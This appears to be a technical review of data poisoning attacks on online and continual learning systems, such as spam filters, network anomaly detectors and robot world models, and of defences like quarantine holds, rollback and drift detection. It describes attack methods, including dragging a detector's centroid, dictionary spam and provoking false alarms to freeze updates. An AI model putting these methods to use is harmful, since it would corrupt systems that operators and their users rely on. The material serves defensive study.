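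The detector guards a web server. It represents each request as a point and computes the centroid, or average, of recent normal requests. It flags any request more than a distance r from the centroid as an attack. Accepted requests update the centroid so that the detector can follow changes in normal traffic. An attacker whose exploit lies just outside the boundary can send harmless requests just inside it, on the side nearest the exploit. Each request moves the centroid and the boundary slightly towards the exploit, so the attacker can place the next one a little further out. Eventually the exploit falls inside the boundary. Kloft and Laskov prove that this is the attacker's best strategy, and they measure his progress as the displacement of the centroid in units of r. They assume that he always knows the current model.

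| Situation | Displacement the attacker can achieve |
|---|---|
| The detector averages all data it has ever accepted, starting with n points, and the attacker sends i more | At most ln(1 + i/n) |
| The detector averages a window of fixed size n, and the attacker supplies all new data | i/n, without limit |
| As above, but he supplies only a share ν of new data and the detector accepts every honest point | On average at most ν/(1 − ν), however long he continues |
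| As above, but the detector can reject honest points, and updates stop if it rejects more than a share α of them | On average at most (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)) |

If a detector starts with 1,000 points, an attacker needs about 19,100 malicious points to move its centroid by three radii when it keeps all its data, and 3,000 when it uses a window. Keeping all data makes large displacements harder, but it also makes the detector adapt more and more slowly to legitimate change, even though the purpose of updating it is to follow such change. It offers little protection against small displacements, since moving the centroid by 0.18 radii takes 197 malicious points instead of 180.

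In each step, the attacker's points move the centroid forward by ν/n on average. Honest points still centre on the original position, so they move it back by (1 − ν)D/n, where D is the displacement so far. This backward movement grows with D until the two cancel at the limit, D = ν/(1 − ν). An attacker with 5 percent of the data can therefore displace the centroid by only about 0.05 radii.

That balance fails if the boundary moves so far from honest requests that the detector starts to reject them. The rejected requests no longer pull the centroid back, so the attacker can move it quickly. Kloft and Laskov propose monitoring the false-alarm rate. If it passes a threshold α, the operator restores a safe version and switches off updates for a while, which amounts to a rollback followed by a triggered hold. With α at 0.5 percent, the limit on how far an attacker with 5 percent of the data can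 move the centroid rises only from 0.053 to 0.058 radii.

They tested this on real web traffic from a German research institute and 20 known exploits. The exploits lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the boundary, so by the formula an attacker would need to supply between 5.5 and 15.2 percent of all traffic. For the most distant exploit, a simulated attack succeeded when the attacker supplied 16 percent of the traffic and failed at 14 percent. Even 5 percent is a lot of traffic on a busy site, but an attacker could easily supply that much on a quiet one.

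The operator needs enough data to estimate the false-alarm rate before deciding whether to train on the data. In the journal version of *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov therefore suggest caching the training data, for example for 24 hours, and applying them only once the estimate is reliable. This short, unconditional hold helps because it gives the operator time to make that estimate. If all the data were released unexamined after the hold, the limit would stay at ν/(1 − ν), since it depends on the attacker's share of the data and not on when the data arrive.

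By the same reasoning, a quarantine that holds the wrong reports can make things worse. Suppose 5 of every 100 reports are false but look ordinary, and the provider holds half of the honest ones because they look unusual. The false reports then rise from 5 to 9.5 percent of the training data, and the limit doubles from 0.053 to 0.105.

These results cover one simple detector. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, offer a more general method for models that update on every example. Their attacker also watches each update and chooses the next poisoned example accordingly, but each example is his only with a fixed probability. The method is to find a function λ of the model's state θ, and a number C, such that whatever the state and whatever the poison,

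loss at θ ≤ C + λ(θ) − (average of λ after the next update).

When we sum this over a long run, all the λ terms cancel except the first and last, so the attacker can't push the long-run average loss above C. Finding a λ that makes C small is hard, but Bose and colleagues do it for estimating an average and for linear classifiers. On image tasks with 1 to 5 percent poisoned data, the losses from the attacks they tried stayed below the certified limit. They leave deep networks to future work.

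Bose and colleagues point out that Wang and Feizi's attacker poisons a finished dataset all at once, without reacting to the trained model. This shouldn't matter for bounded earliness, because the proof already assumes the attacker controls every vote from a model trained since the attack began. It could matter for bounded duration, because a poisoned filter changes which reports honest users file, and this feedback can keep the data skewed after the attacker stops.

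### When poison looks like drift

In the cases so far, the honest data outnumbered the poison or came before it. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, study an attacker who keeps returning. Their model learns from T batches in sequence, and each update carries a penalty (regularization) for moving away from the previous model. A strong penalty slows learning, and an infinite one rejects the batch, so the penalty works rather like a partial quarantine.

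Hu and Duan assume an attacker who knows the current model and the current batch. He can alter the inputs and labels in K of the T batches, with an average squared change of at most M in each. He wants to make the model worse in general, not to plant a backdoor. His changes can push the data consistently in one direction, which Hu and Duan call a shifted attack, or be noise that averages to zero.

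| Batches poisoned | Size of change M | Type of change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed share of all batches | Grows more slowly than T | Shift | No guarantee is possible |
| A fixed share of all batches | Grows at least as fast as T | Shift or noise | No guarantee is possible |
| A fixed number, however long the stream | Grows at least as fast as T | Shift or noise | The model still converges, with a check on recent updates |
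| A fixed share of all batches | Grows more slowly than T | Noise | The model converges, and a better penalty speeds it up |

The proof of the impossibility result for shifts needs only a model with one number in it. Say the true value is w*, and the attacker adds the same amount Δ to every label. Let m be the model's average error. Each update mixes the old model with the new batch, keeping a proportion c of the old, so

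m (new) − Δ = c × (m (old) − Δ).

If the operator lets the model learn freely, the product of the c values tends to zero and m ends up at Δ, which means the model has fully learned the false value. If the penalty is strong enough to prevent this, the model never fully corrects its initial error, even when there is no attack. No intermediate penalty avoids both problems, because the attack data are exactly what honest users would supply if the truth had moved to w* + Δ.

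The attacker in this proof poisons every batch, which is extreme, and the result concerns only methods that adjust the penalty. An operator can avoid it by using an independent source of truth, such as the shop itself confirming its new receipts, but not by holding the same labels for longer. In the case of large noise, averaging T batches reduces the variance by a factor of T at most, so noise whose variance grows with T never fades.

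For rare attacks, Hu and Duan propose checking each update against the previous one. A large jump may mean that a poisoned batch is corrupting a good model or that a good batch is correcting a poisoned one. Their score combines the last two updates to cancel the influence of everything earlier. If the score is much higher than its recent average, the operator discards both updates and goes back to the model from before them. This requires storing only three versions of the model.

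With this check, the model's remaining error is of order K²/T for a fixed chance of a false alarm, so if the attacker poisons twice as many batches, the stream has to be four times as long to give the same bound. The check caught every attack in tests on two image datasets, each split into 100 batches with 10 poisoned. On one dataset, test accuracy looked stable throughout the attacks, so an operator watching only accuracy would have missed them.

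The K²/T bound assumes linear regression, an attacker who alters only the labels, and a true relation that stays the same in every batch. A real change in that relation also raises the score, and the operator would then discard two good updates. The theorem therefore covers only streams without concept drift, but operators need a quarantine mainly because drift and poisoning can both occur.

If a large share of batches contains noise, rejecting the noisy ones would leave almost nothing to learn from. Hu and Duan instead strengthen the penalty in the directions where noise does the most harm. They prove that this reduces the error faster than an existing method, but only for a special case where the data stay statistically the same.

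### What a delay costs

Online learning theory uses regret to measure how much waiting hurts performance. A model's regret over T rounds of prediction is its total loss minus that of the best fixed model chosen in hindsight. Without delay, good methods keep regret on the order of √T, so regret per round shrinks towards zero as T grows.

If each correct answer arrives d rounds late, the regret over T rounds is of order √((1 + d)T). Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, credit the method that achieves this to Weinberger and Ordentlich. The operator runs d + 1 separate models in rotation. With one round a day and a delay of seven days, there are eight models, and each makes a prediction every eighth day. The answer to a model's last prediction arrives before its next turn, so each model learns as if there were no delay. Each has a regret of order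 √(T/(d + 1)), and adding up d + 1 of these gives √((d + 1)T). If each answer reveals the loss of every possible prediction, no method can do better in the worst case, because the data might change only once every d + 1 rounds, and by the time the model learns of one change, the next has happened.

For 365 nightly runs, ignoring constants, a week's delay raises regret from about 19 to about 54. The penalty is smaller if the data are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Joulani and colleagues show that the delay then adds an amount that hardly depends on the number of runs, instead of multiplying the regret. In both cases the average daily penalty shrinks over time, which makes a permanent one-week hold seem to do little harm.

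Waiting seems to do little harm because the model is compared with the best fixed model. If the right answers keep changing, every fixed model does badly, so a stale model can match the best one and still send a lot of good mail to junk. Dynamic regret is a stricter measure that compares the model with a sequence of models that can change every round. Bounds on dynamic regret depend on how far that sequence moves. *Adaptivity and Non-stationarity* (2021) defines the sequence's path length, P, as the sum of the distances between successive models.

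According to Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Regret of Convex and Smooth Functions*, the best possible regret bound for convex losses without delay is of order √(T(1 + P)), where T is the number of rounds and P is the total distance the target moves. For answers up to d rounds late, *Non-stationary Online Convex Optimization with Arbitrary Delays* (Wan, Yao and colleagues, 2023) gives a bound of order √(dT(1 + P)), in which delay and movement multiply each other. If the target moves a fixed distance every round, P grows in proportion to T, and so does the bound. The bound on average regret per round then does not shrink over time, and it increases with the delay.

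If a model copies the best answer from d days ago and the target moves v units a day in one direction, the model is always dv units behind. More data of the same age won't close the gap.

Under mild assumptions, the bounds of Wan and colleagues depend on the average delay rather than the longest one. This favours triggered holds, which keep the average low because most data are never delayed. All of these bounds assume that the answers are true when they arrive, so they measure the harm waiting causes but not the harm it prevents.

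### A break-even rule

An operator facing an alarm has to compare the two. Let p be the chance that the alarm is an attack, c the daily loss from a stale model, h the number of days held, r the chance that review catches the poison, and D the damage if it gets into the model. If the shift is honest, holding costs ch. If it is an attack, holding saves rD on average. Holding therefore pays if p × rD is greater than (1 − p) × ch, which rearranges to

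p > ch / (ch + rD).

Suppose staleness does 1 unit of harm a day, the hold lasts a week, review catches 60 percent of attacks and a successful attack does 200 units of harm. Holding the data is then worthwhile if p, the probability that an alarm is due to an attack, exceeds 7/(7 + 120), or about 5.5 percent. If the provider gets twelve alarms a year and one is due to an attack, p is about 8 percent, so holding is worthwhile. If a more sensitive detector gives 24 alarms a year for the same single attack, p falls to about 4 percent, which is below the threshold.

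The table changes one or two of these numbers at a time. The last column is the average gain from holding when one alarm in ten is an attack.

| Case | Threshold for p | Gain at p = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| c = 1, h = 7, r = 0.6, D = 200 | 5.5% | 5.7 |
| Review catches only 10 percent | 26% | −4.3 |
| Damage is only 20 | 37% | −5.1 |
| One-day hold, review catches 20 percent | 2.4% | 3.1 |
| 30-day hold, review catches 80 percent | 16% | −11 |
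| Review catches nothing | 100% | −6.3 |

If review catches nothing, the threshold is 100 percent and holding the data is never worthwhile. The one-day hold has the lowest threshold but gains less than the week-long hold because reviewers have less time. At p = 10 percent, one more day is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of catching the poison by at least 4.5 percentage points. Few operators know their r well enough to make that calculation.

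Narrow holds are easier to justify under this rule. If the provider holds reports about one sender out of a thousand, and this reduces c to a thousandth of its value, the threshold drops to about 0.006 percent. Nearly every alarm would then justify a hold, as long as somebody has time to review them all. The rule doesn't account for reviewers' time or the honest data they reject by mistake.

The calculation also assumes that staleness does the same harm every day. If the daily loss grows by one unit each day, as it might when the mail keeps changing, a week's delay loses 28 units and the threshold rises to 19 percent. It further assumes that holding data does no harm during an attack, although the quarantine usually holds back honest reports too. With a constant daily loss, counting that harm raises the threshold only from 5.5 to 5.8 percent.

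The damage D is harder to estimate. It should include only damage the hold can still prevent, which excludes damage from poison that entered the model before the alarm. An operator who can quickly roll back a poisoned model has a smaller D and less reason to hold. But an average of 200 may include a small chance of a disaster, and an operator who could not survive one may want to hold even well below the threshold.

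Finally, the rule takes p as given, but attackers can adapt to the rule. If a spammer sets off alarms only to stop the filter from learning, the provider loses 7 units each time. Catching his reports prevents no loss if training on them would have done no harm.

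## Experiments with poisoned data streams

Researchers have measured two of the quantities in the break-even rule, the damage from poisoned data and the chance of catching it, by poisoning models on purpose. They mostly use simulations in which they act as both attacker and operator. Their hypothetical attackers range from those who can only send email to those who can read the model's weights before choosing each example.

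### Spam that teaches a filter to block good mail

In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in good mail, then combines the scores of the most informative words in a new message. In the experiment, an organization regularly retrains the filter on all its users' mail. The attacker can send email but can't choose its label, so everything he sends goes into training correctly labeled as spam.

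An advertiser can attack a spam filter by sending messages that contain tens of thousands of ordinary words. After training on them, the filter treats those words as evidence of spam and sends good mail that contains them to junk. Users who keep losing good mail may switch the filter off, and then his advertisements get through. With 10,000 training messages, 101 attack messages made the filter useless to most people. The attacker needed to know only which language his victims write in. A word list from online discussion groups did more damage than a dictionary.

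This attack is larger than its 1 percent share of messages suggests. When it made up 2 percent of messages, the discussion-group version contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail.

Checking labels would not catch these messages, because they really are spam. Nelson and colleagues' defence, Reject On Negative Impact, instead tests how each message affects the filter. It trains a small filter on 20 messages, with and without the new one, and compares the errors on 50 others. It does this for five random samples and rejects the message if the average harm is large. In a small trial, every dictionary message reduced the number of good messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while none of 120 ordinary spam messages reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between those two numbers caught all the attack messages and none of the ordinary spam.

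The impact test failed against a narrower attack, which tries to block one particular message, such as a rival's bid for a contract. The attacker guesses words that the bid will contain and puts them in his spam. With 300 attack messages added to an inbox of 5,000, guessing 30 percent of the words changed how the filter classified 60 percent of the target messages. The test couldn't identify the attack messages because they affect an email that hasn't arrived yet. Quarantine could help if the bid arrives while the attack messages are still held, because the filter won't have trained on them.

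Concept drift is a problem for the impact test too. If legitimate receipts start to look like last year's phishing, training on them may well cause errors on last year's mail. The harmless messages in the trial were ordinary spam, so the trial didn't measure how many legitimate messages of a new kind the test would reject.

### Raising the dose over several weeks

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) tested an attack on a network anomaly detector in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, using traffic data from Abilene, an internet backbone with 12 nodes. The detector learns the main patterns in how traffic rises and falls together across the network's links, and flags traffic that doesn't fit. To flood a victim with traffic undetected, the attacker starts sending irregular amounts of junk traffic along the same route a week beforehand, so that the detector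 learns to treat large swings on that route as normal.

Without poisoning, the detector missed 4 percent of floods. When the attacker added an average of 4 percent to the traffic on the route, the miss rate doubled, and at 10 percent it reached 24 percent. The attack worked best when the attacker could see the current traffic on his link and add the most when it was already heavy.

The attacker did better still when he raised the extra traffic slowly. With volume growing 5 percent a week over three weeks, half of his floods got past the detector. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) call this the "boiling frog" scheme in *Antidote*. They explain that the operator retrains the detector every week on the previous week's traffic, after removing whatever the detector flagged. The detector therefore screens its own training data, and each week's poison makes it more tolerant of the next week's,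 much as an attacker can drag a centroid by staying just inside the boundary.

A one-week hold would delay each step of this attack by a week but wouldn't prevent any of them. Comparing the held traffic with a month-old reference would help more, because 5 percent growth over three weeks compounds to about 16 percent. But legitimate traffic also grows, so the older reference would produce more false alarms.

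The 2009 defence changed the detector and did not quarantine any data. The original detector finds the patterns with the most variance, which a few extreme values can raise a lot. Rubinstein and colleagues replaced variance with a measure based on medians, which extreme values hardly affect, and adjusted the alarm threshold to match. With moderate amounts of junk traffic, the old detector did little better than random guessing, while poisoning had little effect on the new one. Without an attack, their error rates were about the same. For this problem, robust training looks better than a quarantine, since it needs no reviewers and causes no delay. Like any method based on medians, though, it relies on clean measurements outnumbering poisoned ones.

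### Damage that waits for the last batch

In 2021 Pang, Yang and colleagues showed in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* that poisoning need not cause a gradual decline in accuracy that an operator could notice. Their attack begins with a preparatory phase that leaves accuracy almost intact but makes the model extremely sensitive to one later batch.

The most dramatic result comes from a simulation of federated learning, in which many devices compute updates from their own data and send them to a shared model. The model classified small photographs into ten classes and had already trained for 20,000 updates. Over the next 1,000 updates, the attack lowered its accuracy only from 83.38 to 82.09 percent. One more update, on a clean batch, lowered it to 27.66 percent. A conventional attack that poisoned only one batch lowered the model's accuracy to 72.07 percent.

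This attacker knows the state of the model at every step and, in the federated simulation, even the random numbers that select the devices. In an ordinary online learner, when the attacker could only alter images slightly, the largest drop from the last batch was about 12 percentage points. Four standard anomaly detectors also scored the altered images as more normal than conventionally poisoned ones.

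Pang and colleagues tested a cap on the size of each update. Tightening the cap a hundredfold kept accuracy after the last batch at 80.98 percent instead of 27.66 percent. However, tight caps slow learning from clean data.

If this attack set off an alarm, quarantining the latest data would isolate the wrong batch. Reviewers would find nothing wrong with that batch, and the model saved just before it would already be primed, so the operator would have to go back 1,000 updates. But a simple test before deployment would keep the collapsed model from reaching users, because its accuracy would be only 27.66 percent. The attack therefore mainly threatens systems that deploy each update immediately.

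A hold might also make the attack less effective. The attacker tailors each batch to the current model, and the model would have changed by the time the batch left a week-long quarantine. An attacker who knew the length of the hold and could predict what data the model would train on in the meantime might get around this.

Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*, detect poisoned examples by their tailoring to the current model. They give each new example to the current model and to an older saved version, and measure how much the predicted probabilities differ. The difference is larger for poisoned examples than for clean ones because poisoned examples fit the current model unusually closely. Comparing the model with a version from one pass through the data earlier hardly separated poisoned from clean examples, but using a version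 from 20 passes earlier separated them much better.

This measure also responds differently to an ordinary distribution shift. When Zhu and colleagues gave pictures of house numbers to a model trained on everyday objects, the disagreement grew less with the age of the saved version than it did for poison. That's promising for a quarantine, which has to tell attacks from legitimate new data, but they tested only one kind of new data, and a very obvious one. They alter the suspect examples to cancel the poison, then train on them instead of holding them back. The method depends on the attacker using the current model to design his data, so it may miss a spammer who just marks his own mail "not spam".

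### How much good data a filter throws away

Filters that reject outliers also reject unusual legitimate examples. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) measured this trade-off for simple classifiers that update on every example. An attacker who knew the current model and the filter's exact rule supplied one in ten examples.

The experiments compared three filters. One rejects examples whose values are too large overall, and another rejects examples too far from the average of their class. The third, called Slab, measures that distance only along the line that joins the averages of the two classes. Slab did best on all four datasets and the size filter did worst. Error rates were mostly lowest when the filter kept 70 or 90 percent of the examples. Stricter filters removed too much of what the model needed to learn, and looser ones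 let the poison take effect too fast.

A filter that keeps 70 to 90 percent of honest examples would set aside 1,000 to 3,000 honest reports a day from the email provider's 10,000, which is a lot for reviewers to check.

The difficulty of the task mattered as much as the choice of filter. Wang and colleagues constructed two extreme cases in which the only filter was a size limit and there was one poisoned example for every ten honest ones. In the first, a single feature determines the answer for each example, and the attacker can't cause errors on more than 10 percent of honest examples. In the second, there are 10,000 features, each honest example is informative about only one of them, and the attacker can almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million honest examples. Real datasets fell between these extremes. On a medical dataset with nine features, honest data quickly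 reversed the effect of the poison, while on film reviews the attack could cause more errors than there were poisoned examples.

Slab and the class-average filter compute their averages from a starting dataset that the attacker cannot alter, and the clean data in the experiments did not drift. After a real shift, those averages would be out of date, and the filters would probably reject many more clean examples.

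### One bad batch and a saved checkpoint

A model that learns in stages is also vulnerable because learning new material can overwrite what it learned earlier. In *PACOL*, Liu and Ditzler (2023) exploited this by slightly altering a small share of the images in later tasks, without changing any labels, so that the model forgot an earlier task. Their attacker uses the model itself to work out the alterations.

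*Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025, published in 2026) considers a much more limited attacker, who supplies one batch of training data and knows nothing about the model or the other batches. The attacker only blurs images. In the main experiment, a neural network learns 100 classes of small images, 50 in the first batch and ten in each of the next five. It keeps no old images, and training penalizes changes to its answers about classes it has already learned.

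The attacker blurs either every image in the fourth batch or every image in half of that batch's classes. The second attack can lead the network to use blur as a shortcut for telling classes apart. The table gives final accuracy in percent. The older-class figures for the two attacks are calculated from the other columns. The last row is a calculation that assumes skipping the batch leaves accuracy on all other classes the same as it would be without an attack.

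| Fourth batch | Older classes | Classes in this batch | Later classes | Average over six batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 30.6 | 61.7 | 69.7 | 48.8 |
| Every image blurred | 17.3 | 45.5 | 68.6 | 39.1 |
| Half the classes blurred | 23.5 | 44.3 | 62.3 | 39.9 |
| Detected and skipped | 30.6 | 0 | 69.7 | 38.5 |

When Pawlak and colleagues trained on all 100 classes together, the same blur hurt only the blurred classes, but in continual learning it also hurt classes whose images the attacker did not alter. An operator who set aside part of the batch to test the model would notice little, because the test images would be blurred too. Storing 2,000 old images and mixing them into each training run prevented almost all the damage to the unaltered classes.

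The proposed defence saves a checkpoint before each batch, trains on the batch, and then tests whether the batch was poisoned. If the test is positive, the operator restores the checkpoint and moves on to the next batch. The test measures how much training changed the average activity in each layer of the network and adds up these changes from layer to layer. The total climbs faster for poisoned batches than for clean ones. The alarm threshold comes from training on one clean batch several times with different random starting points.

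With the threshold set at the steepest climb among those clean runs, the test caught 80 percent of the fully blurred batches and 60 percent of the half-blurred ones. A slightly lower threshold, the 90th percentile of the clean runs, raised these rates to 85 and 70 percent and wrongly flagged 2.2 percent of clean batches. A still lower threshold caught 80 percent of half-blurred batches but flagged one clean batch in five. Pawlak and colleagues describe the test set as 92 percent clean, but their percentages fit 45 clean and 20 poisoned batches, so 2.2 percent would be a single false alarm.

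Poisoned batches would be much rarer in practice. If one batch in 100 were half-blurred, the better threshold would flag about three clean batches for each poisoned one it caught, so skipping every flagged batch would mostly throw away good data.

The reported results cover only what happens when the poison gets through, not accuracy after a rollback. According to the calculation in the table, a successful rollback raises average accuracy on the other five batches by 7 to 8 points. But the network never learns the ten skipped classes, which cancels the gain in the overall average. If the operator holds the batch instead of skipping it and can obtain sharp versions of the blurred pictures, the network can still learn those classes.

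The defence also needs a clean batch near the start of the stream to use as a reference. The experiments used the second batch, because the reference must have as many classes as the batches that follow. If an attacker had poisoned the reference, the threshold would be too high and later poisoned batches could go undetected. The clean test batches all came from the same image collection as the reference, so the results don't show how often the test would flag a clean batch of unfamiliar data.

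### Screening a robot's experience

The most recent of these attacks targets world models, which predict the outcome of each possible action so that a robot can plan. Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, consider a developer who trains a world model on a large general dataset and then periodically fine-tunes it on records from a deployed robot. Each record contains a situation, the robot's action and the outcome. The attacker has access to the logging system and changes only the outcome, in a limited share of records. In the main experiments, the attacker also knows the model's design, its original weights and how the developer fine-tunes it.

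The attacker first looks for a false world model that is close to the truth but leads to bad plans. The attacker then alters records so that fine-tuning pushes the real model towards the false one, keeping each change about as small as the model's normal prediction errors.

The records wait in a buffer before fine-tuning, so the setting resembles a quarantine with automated checks. Hu and colleagues tried screening the records by rejecting those far from the model's predictions and by running a CUSUM-style detector along each sequence. They also tried a training method meant to resist poisoning, and monitored the model's predictions after fine-tuning. The attack evaded these defences and caused large falls in performance on simulated control tasks.

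These defences were not designed to stop this attack, so better ones may exist. But a filter based on prediction errors can do little to separate poisoned records from honest ones if their errors are similar, and tightening it would mostly remove honest records. Testing the updated robot on its tasks in a safe trial would be more direct, since the attack is meant to make it do them badly.

### Attacking the quarantine itself

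All these attackers want the operator to train on their data, but an attacker can also gain when the operator refuses to train. The 2020 study *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, by Korycki and Krawczyk, examines injected data that imitate concept drift or hide it. They distinguish attacks that corrupt individual examples from attacks that inject a whole false concept, a consistent set of examples that makes the world appear to have changed.

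Many drift detectors give two signals. After a warning, the system starts storing recent examples and training a replacement model on them in the background. It puts the replacement into service after a full alarm. If false data set off the alarm, the replacement has learned from a buffer full of it. A quarantine prevents this harm, which is Korycki and Krawczyk's main concern, but it lets anyone who can set off the alarm keep the model out of date.

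Suppose a spammer has found new wording that gets past an email provider's filter. The filter would normally learn to catch it within days from users who press "spam". The provider uses the CUSUM detector from earlier, with a threshold of 5 and a standard deviation of 1,000 reports, and an alarm holds all reports for a week. On an otherwise average day, the spammer can trigger an alarm with 5,500 extra "not spam" reports. Repeating this every week, which takes about 8 percent as many reports as honest users send, keeps the hold in place permanently. The filter then always learns late, or not at all if reviewers reject all the held reports.

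The spammer doesn't need any of his reports to reach training. Some can even be truthful, so that reviewers find nothing to reject.

An attacker can also weaken the defence by repeatedly provoking false alarms. In the earlier break-even example, one of the year's twelve alarms was due to an attack worth stopping. Adding 52 provoked alarms reduces that share to one in 64, or about 1.6 percent, which is below the 5.5 percent threshold for holding data. A provider who followed the rule would stop holding data, and the next poisoned batch would go straight into training.

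Injected data can also slow the response to a real change. Suppose the provider regularly re-estimates the normal spread of daily counts, and the spammer gradually makes the counts more erratic until the standard deviation doubles to 2,000. A real rise of 1,000 reports a day is then only half a standard deviation, and the average delay before an alarm grows from about 10 days to 38. The junk traffic on the Abilene network worked similarly.

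Korycki and Krawczyk propose a detector that learns to reconstruct typical examples and signals drift when its reconstructions get worse. Its training limits the influence of corrupted examples, and they report that it is highly robust whether a stream has many labels or few. This should make it harder to trigger alarms with scattered false data. A consistent false concept is harder to handle because it can look exactly like real drift.

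### Do limits per source help?

An obvious way to prevent provoked holds is to limit how much each source can contribute. If the provider counts at most one report per account per day, a spammer with 50 accounts can add only 50 reports to the daily count, far too few to cause an alarm. The provider has to apply the limit before the detector counts the reports, because if it applies the limit only at the training step, the surge still starts a hold.

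A spammer with 5,500 accounts still triggers an alarm every week, so the limit works only as well as the provider's control over who can open an account.

The experiments give indirect evidence, because they measure how the damage from poison depends on the attacker's share of the data, not how easily an attacker can trigger a hold. Pawlak and colleagues found that blurring images had little effect unless the attacker corrupted nearly all the images in the affected classes. Mixing several suppliers' images of each class into every batch should therefore stop that attack. Limiting the attacker's share did less against Pang and colleagues' attack on an online learner. Cutting the altered share of each batch from 100 to 10 percent only reduced the damage from the last batch from 12.0 to 6.2 points. In the SpamBayes attack, 1 percent of messages was enough because each message was so long, so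 a limit there would have to count words as well as messages.

The provider can also limit the hold to reports from the accounts behind a surge. A spammer who triggers the hold then mostly freezes his own reports, and the filter keeps learning from everyone else's. The provider has to choose the accounts well, since a rule that holds reports from all new accounts also holds those from honest newcomers.

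Holding reports by subject is riskier because an attacker can choose which shop is harmed. If a burst of reports about one shop makes the provider hold every report about that shop, an attacker can flood the provider with reports about the shop's receipts. The provider then sets aside the honest reports along with the attacker's, and the receipts keep going to junk.

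## Experiments comparing holding, retraining and rolling back

Caution has drawbacks even when nobody is attacking. To measure these, researchers replay recorded data streams and test different policies on the same changes. In the fullest comparison so far, Sadeghian and colleagues used 13 streams to compare a policy that can retrain, wait or roll back with simpler policies that mostly just retrain. The streams contain genuine drift and broken feeds but no attacks.

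### Three conditions, a test and two holds

Their graduated policy is a state machine. At any moment it is serving normally, in one of two stages of a canary test, or in one of two holds. From normal service, it retrains only when three conditions are true together:

1. A drift detector has raised an alarm.
2. At least 70 percent of the labels have arrived for the training window, which covers 2,700 examples from the estimated start of the change.
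3. The current model's accuracy is at least 5 percentage points lower than before the change.

If the alarm goes off but either of the other conditions fails, the policy alerts a human and keeps the current model. It can still retrain later, once enough labels arrive or accuracy falls far enough.

The new model then handles a fifth of the traffic until 300 of its examples have labels, and all of the traffic until another 600 do. It fails if it is more than 3 points less accurate than the old model, if it does worse than always guessing the most common answer, or if the inputs stay visibly corrupt. To replace the old model for good, it must also be the correct one in a large enough share of the examples that only one of the two models gets right. If there are 100 such examples, it must be correct on at least 55.

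Failure leads to one of the two holds described earlier, which suspend retraining for up to 1,500 examples if the model is poor and up to 5,000 if the inputs are corrupt.

Sadeghian and colleagues use "quarantine" in a narrower sense, for an input filter that keeps visibly corrupt examples out of the drift detector's updates. The model still classifies these examples, and its mistakes on them still count. Nobody reviews the examples or releases them later, so the experiments test postponed retraining, not a store of suspect training examples.

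### Cheap and expensive retraining

Each policy earns one point per correct prediction and loses points for its actions. The penalty for a retrain is expressed as a number of errors. The penalty for an alert is 5 percent of that number, and the penalty for a rollback is 20 percent.

When a retrain counted as much against the score as one error, frequent retraining scored best on every stream, apart from ties on a stream with no drift. The best policy retrained either every 2,700 examples or at every alarm. On a stream of 581,012 forest plots, where the task is to identify the tree cover, retraining at every alarm scored 401,208, the graduated policy scored 372,416, and never retraining scored 237,095.

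At higher prices the ranking changes. On four streams, the graduated policy beats all three alternatives (detector-triggered retraining, periodic retraining and no response) within some range of prices.

| Stream | Price of one retrain, in errors |
|---|---|
| Electricity prices, with a temporary fault and then a sudden change in the correct answers | 41 to 1,013 |
| Forest cover | 146 to 1,706 |
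| Forest cover, with label noise that builds up gradually | 162 to 1,984 |
| Electricity prices, with a sudden change in the correct answers | 237 to 961 |

Below each range, at least one of the retraining policies does better, and above it, leaving the model alone does best. Four other streams have no such range, and on the remaining five its endpoints varied between runs. The four streams with a consistent range come from only two original datasets. Sadeghian and colleagues had planned to test values between 0.1 and 5 errors, so all the ranges lie far above the values they expected to matter.

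The comparison could count the risk of a retrain as well as its computing time. Suppose each retrain has a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting in poisoned data that cause 100,000 errors. The expected damage is then 100 errors per retrain, which falls inside the first range and below the other three. This estimate assumes that every retrain is equally risky, which is wrong if attackers trigger the alarms. Like the study, it also weights all errors equally, so a rare, severe error such as a lost contract counts the same as a misplaced newsletter.

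A simpler cautious policy, with no canary test and no holds, often did better than the graduated policy. After an alarm, it retrains only if the estimated loss of accuracy, multiplied by the expected number of examples until the next alarm, is at least the penalty for retraining, which is measured in errors. With penalties of up to 10 errors, it did better on 10 of the 13 streams. With a penalty of 1,000 errors, it did better on seven and worse on five.

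On the electricity stream with a sudden change, the graduated policy averaged 2 retrains per run before the change, compared with 17 for detector-triggered retraining, over 30 runs. Fewer early retrains give bad data fewer chances to get into the model. Not all of the early retrains were mistakes, because the original electricity data already contained some drift. When each retrain was counted as one error, the graduated policy also scored 1,225 points less on this stream, out of about 31,000.

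The canary test causes part of the policy's loss. With the penalty set at one error, switching off the test, which also removes all rollbacks, raised the score on 11 of 13 streams. On the forest streams, the policy retrained about 99 times per run without the test, instead of 60. A test on 600 examples can reliably detect only differences of roughly 2 to 3 points, so it can miss smaller improvements that still add up over tens of thousands of examples. The test stopped some bad models, but on these streams the policy lost more from rejecting good models than it gained from stopping bad ones.

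### Corruption that the filter catches, and corruption that it misses

To test the filter, Sadeghian and colleagues corrupted a stream of flight records used to predict delays. In the blatant version, they replaced every value with a random one from the same column's range. This can leave a column's average almost unchanged, so the filter also checks how much values jump from one record to the next. The filter caught 99.9 percent of the corrupted records and flagged no clean ones.

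In the subtle version, they changed the units in some records and deleted some values, staying within the filter's limits. The filter caught 0.5 percent. The corruption still raised the model's error rate by 4.1 points.

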